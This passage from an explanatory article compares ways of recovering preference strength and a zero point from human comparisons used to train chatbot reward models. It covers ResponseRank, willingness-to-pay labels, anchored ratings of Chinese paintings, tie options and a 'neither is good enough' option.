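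Coding the answers in equal steps may be part of the problem, since it makes "much better" three times as large as "slightly better". But the test could also have missed a real benefit, because a count of wins gives a spelling mistake and an overdose the same weight. It wouldn't show whether the chatbot had improved most where it mattered.

### Ranking preferences instead of measuring them

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, makes a weaker assumption about strength. It uses strength only to rank comparisons, and only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing. One person's "much better" then never has to equal another's. The method works as follows:

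1. Divide the comparisons into groups. For stated strength, each group contains one annotator's comparisons. For response time, the researchers also divide each annotator's comparisons by the length of the text.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. A faster choice counts as a stronger preference.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
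4. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely, so that every preferred answer scores higher than its rival and stronger preferences get larger gaps.

For a group of two comparisons, where the first preference is stronger and the model's score gaps are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the ranking is

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, since e⁰ = 1. The probability is 0.49 if the gaps are 2 and 1, but only 0.22 if they are 1 and 2, so training pushes the model towards the first arrangement. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

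Ranking the gaps in quality between answers gives more information than ranking the answers alone. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, B is probably better than C, even if nobody compared the two directly. Under fairly mild assumptions, a complete ranking of the gaps determines the answers' scores up to a choice of unit and zero point, but real data contain only a small part of such a ranking.

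Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They took the direction of each preference from one of the four judgments, chosen at random. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, the test in which a reward model must pick out a correct answer.

| Signal used to rank the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
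|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |

Of the three signals, agreement worked best. The gain from stated strength was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps partly because a third of the comparisons were in groups where every comparison had the same stated strength. Response time did no better than a random ranking, and both did worse than using no signal.

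Measuring agreement takes more judgments, however. With it, the reward model matched ordinary Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotators. That is 280 judgments for 70 pairs, compared with 100 judgments for 100 pairs judged once each. A fairer test would have given ordinary Bradley-Terry the same number of judgments.

The agreement score also reflects both how many people agree and how strong their preferences are. A clear preference for the chosen answer adds 1, a slight one adds 0.5, and preferences for the other answer subtract the same amounts. The total is divided by four. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the stated strengths.

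Response time may be worth testing again. In the experiment with tilted bars, it carried more information about the size of a gap than the choice did. But the times recorded in MultiPref also included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, judging several separate qualities and writing justifications. When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times that depended on the gaps, ResponseRank recovered the gaps better than Bradley-Terry did. The correlation between true and learned gaps rose from 0.53 to 0.68 with one simulated model of human choice, and from 0.50 to 0.56 with a noisier one.

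Nobody knows the true gaps in MultiPref, so its results show only that the reward model became better at picking correct answers. Agreement has the same weakness as the share of choices, since an obvious spelling mistake would score higher than an overdose that few people notice.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum responded to their impossibility theorem by asking people to value improvements in money. A labeller reads two answers to a prompt, picks the better one, and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. A $5 improvement should then count as much as five $1 improvements, even if the prompts are unrelated.

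The dataset contains over 25,000 of these judgments from five labellers. Only one labeller judged each pair of answers in the training data, so the figure is also the number of pairs. Several people labelled a small separate set and agreed about 67% of the time, presumably on which answer was better. The labellers estimated that naming a value took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

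Some of the values look sensible. In one pair, the preferred answer explained common data structures, while the other was only the error message "#NAME?", and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers correctly explained "nuclear family" but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the values contained more than noise by training one model on them and another on choices alone. They compared each model's reward gaps with values neither model had seen. The average squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on values, which is good evidence that the values contain something predictable. But only that model had learned to match values, so part of its advantage may come from having learned their usual size. A correlation between predicted and actual values would have separated the two explanations.

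The paper also treats the spread of the values as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the values don't follow a logistic distribution. That seems mistaken, since Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about errors in judging a single pair, not about how the sizes of real differences vary between pairs.

#### Did the prices improve training?

In one experiment, the possible models were simple enough for labellers to judge as a whole. Two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared and valued the answers to each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the values favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where values were right 91.7% of the time and choices 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because either method was right if the labeller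 liked both models equally.)

This test directly checks the main question, whether the prices predict how people make trade-offs between prompts. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because the same people supplied the prices and the verdicts, and they may have reached their verdicts by adding up the prices in their heads. Whitfill and Slocum had also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate results.

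They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the whole dataset and tested how often it favoured the answer that people preferred.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on values |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
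| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on values did better on pairs that people thought important and worse on pairs that differed only in style. But most of the figures are close to 50%, so neither model had learned much about which answers people prefer. The paper reports almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but the win rate rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

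The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained on values favoured the preferred answer in 65.0% of pairs, and the model trained on choices did so in 50.0%. With β = 0.25, both did so in 34.0%, which is worse than chance. Training on values did at least as well as training on choices at all three settings, but the results varied so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

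#### What could be wrong with the prices?

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of other studies as evidence that such payments don't differ greatly from real ones, but that may not hold for something as unfamiliar as a better answer to a stranger's question. The prices people give can also depend on anchors and on what else they see, as with the dictionaries and dinner sets. If a labeller prices an early improvement at $20, that might affect what they offer for the next fifty improvements.

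In part of the dataset, labellers gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued others relative to it, rather than in money. This is magnitude estimation, which failed Narens's tests when people used it to judge sentences. Whitfill and Slocum pooled these values with the monetary ones to get a larger dataset.

A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values. This works only if labellers see a similar mix of pairs, which random assignment would achieve on average. Suppose one labeller sees mostly trivial differences and gives values with a standard deviation of $1, while another sees many serious differences and gives values with a standard deviation of $10. After the division, a punctuation correction that the first labeller values at $2 counts as much as a correction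 to medical advice that the second values at $20.

### Fixing a scale with a few ratings

Another approach has people compare many items and also rate them, without asking how large the differences are. The ratings that people agree on most then set the scale for the rest. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tried this with 150 Chinese paintings, divided equally among flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. A separate group of five experts judged each category.

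Each expert rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brushwork and composition. They could look at example paintings for each score. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five aspects, with ties allowed.

| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (1 is complete agreement) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
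| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

The first two rows give comparisons an advantage, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one rating on each aspect. For the last row, which is fairer, Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, and comparisons still did better. But comparing took the experts about 108 hours in total, while rating took about 7, so they could have rated every painting many more times in the time they spent comparing.

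The researchers combined the two kinds of judgment separately for each aspect of each category:

1. They chose three to six anchor paintings whose ratings varied least between experts, with up to two each at scores of 2, 3 and 4.
2. They gave every painting an Elo rating of 1,500 and updated it after each comparison. If two paintings have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Beating a much weaker painting gains less.
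3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target set by its expert rating. The targets for successive scores are 400 points apart. For example, an anchor with a target of 1,900 that had fallen to 1,800 would move up to 1,815.
4. After 150 passes, they converted the Elo ratings into scores from 1 to 5 with an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to the anchors from all the categories and aspects together.

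As a check, they repeated the calculation with a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. This closer agreement doesn't show that either method came closer to the paintings' true quality. Some of it is also automatic, because giving both methods the same fixed points brings their results closer together.

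The anchors do connect the scores to levels that people understand, which comparisons alone don't. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one. That agreement exists only within each panel. No expert judged more than one category, so the data don't show that a 4 for a landscape means the same as a 4 for a flower painting.

The sizes also depend on the assumption that the ratings are evenly spaced. The researchers placed the targets 400 points apart, which made the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 3 to 4. They chose 400 after trying larger steps because it brought the two calculations closest together, but this doesn't show that experts see the steps as equal.

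Fifty paintings that experts have compared with each other can share six anchors, but a typical prompt in a chatbot's training set has only two answers and one comparison. Unless people also compare answers to different prompts, each prompt would need its own anchor, and developers would have to collect ratings for half of all the answers.

### Ties and "neither is good enough"

Two simpler options can also recover some of the missing information. A tie option lets people report that they see no difference, where a forced choice would record a guess. In one statistical model of ties, the Davidson model that Zhao and colleagues used for their check, the probability of a tie is

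ν × √(ab) / (a + b + ν × √(ab))

where a and b are e raised to the score of each item, and ν is how readily people call a tie. When ν is 1, equally good items tie 33% of the time. If the score gap is 2.20, they tie 23% of the time, and if it is 4.60, 9% of the time. The share of ties therefore provides some information about the size of a difference, though mainly about small ones.

How often people choose a tie seems to depend on their instructions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people marked 39 of 96 comparisons of chatbot conversations as equally good. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) describes a study that instructed people to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five of its 35 annotators chose it in 5 of 600 judgments. The tasks also differed, so the instructions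 may not explain the whole difference.

People given the same instructions also differ in how often they call ties. Among the experts on Chinese painting, one never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. A single value of ν can't describe both experts, and the same problem affects any method that treats a tie as a fixed distance.

An option such as "neither is good enough" provides the missing zero, because annotators must judge both answers against a standard to choose it. Wang and colleagues offered the choice "Neither response is valid", but used it only to clean the dataset, removing any pair for which even one annotator chose it. This also removed the evidence about where the standard lay.

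Suppose instead that people chose the better answer and then said whether both answers, only the better one, or neither was good enough to send. In the earlier example, the answer with the correct drug dose scored −3.00 and the one with the overdose scored −3.41. If people say that only the first is good enough, the passing mark for that prompt lies between those scores. Adding 3.2 to both would put the correct answer at 0.20 and the overdose at −0.21, so that zero means "just good enough". Setting zero this way for every prompt would make a single release threshold meaningful. But people would again apply their own standards, and a strict annotator would set the passing mark higher than a lenient one.

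### What each method restores

The table shows what each method could add to ordinary comparisons if people used it as intended.

| Method | Size of a difference | Zero point | Comparability across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded choices | Roughly, in two or three steps | No | Only if a phrase means the same on every prompt |
| ResponseRank | The order of the sizes | No | Yes, for differences in the same group |
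| Willingness to pay | Yes, if value rises in proportion to money | No | Yes, for differences |
| Comparisons with a few ratings | Yes, if the rating steps are equal | Yes | Yes, if raters apply the same standard |
| Tie option | Only for small differences | No | No |
| "Neither is good enough" | No | Yes | Only for whether an answer passes |

Willingness to pay is the most direct attempt to measure preferences in the common unit that training needs, but it can't support a release threshold, because a much improved answer may still be bad. Ratings and a "neither is good enough" option can support a threshold, but they bring back differences between raters. A developer who needs both a unit and a threshold could ask raters for a price and a pass mark on the same pair, although the studies don't test that combination.

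All six methods fail if the judge doesn't notice the difference that matters. Someone who doesn't know the right dose may call the answer recommending an overdose "slightly better" because it reads well, offer a dollar for it, and say that both answers are good enough.
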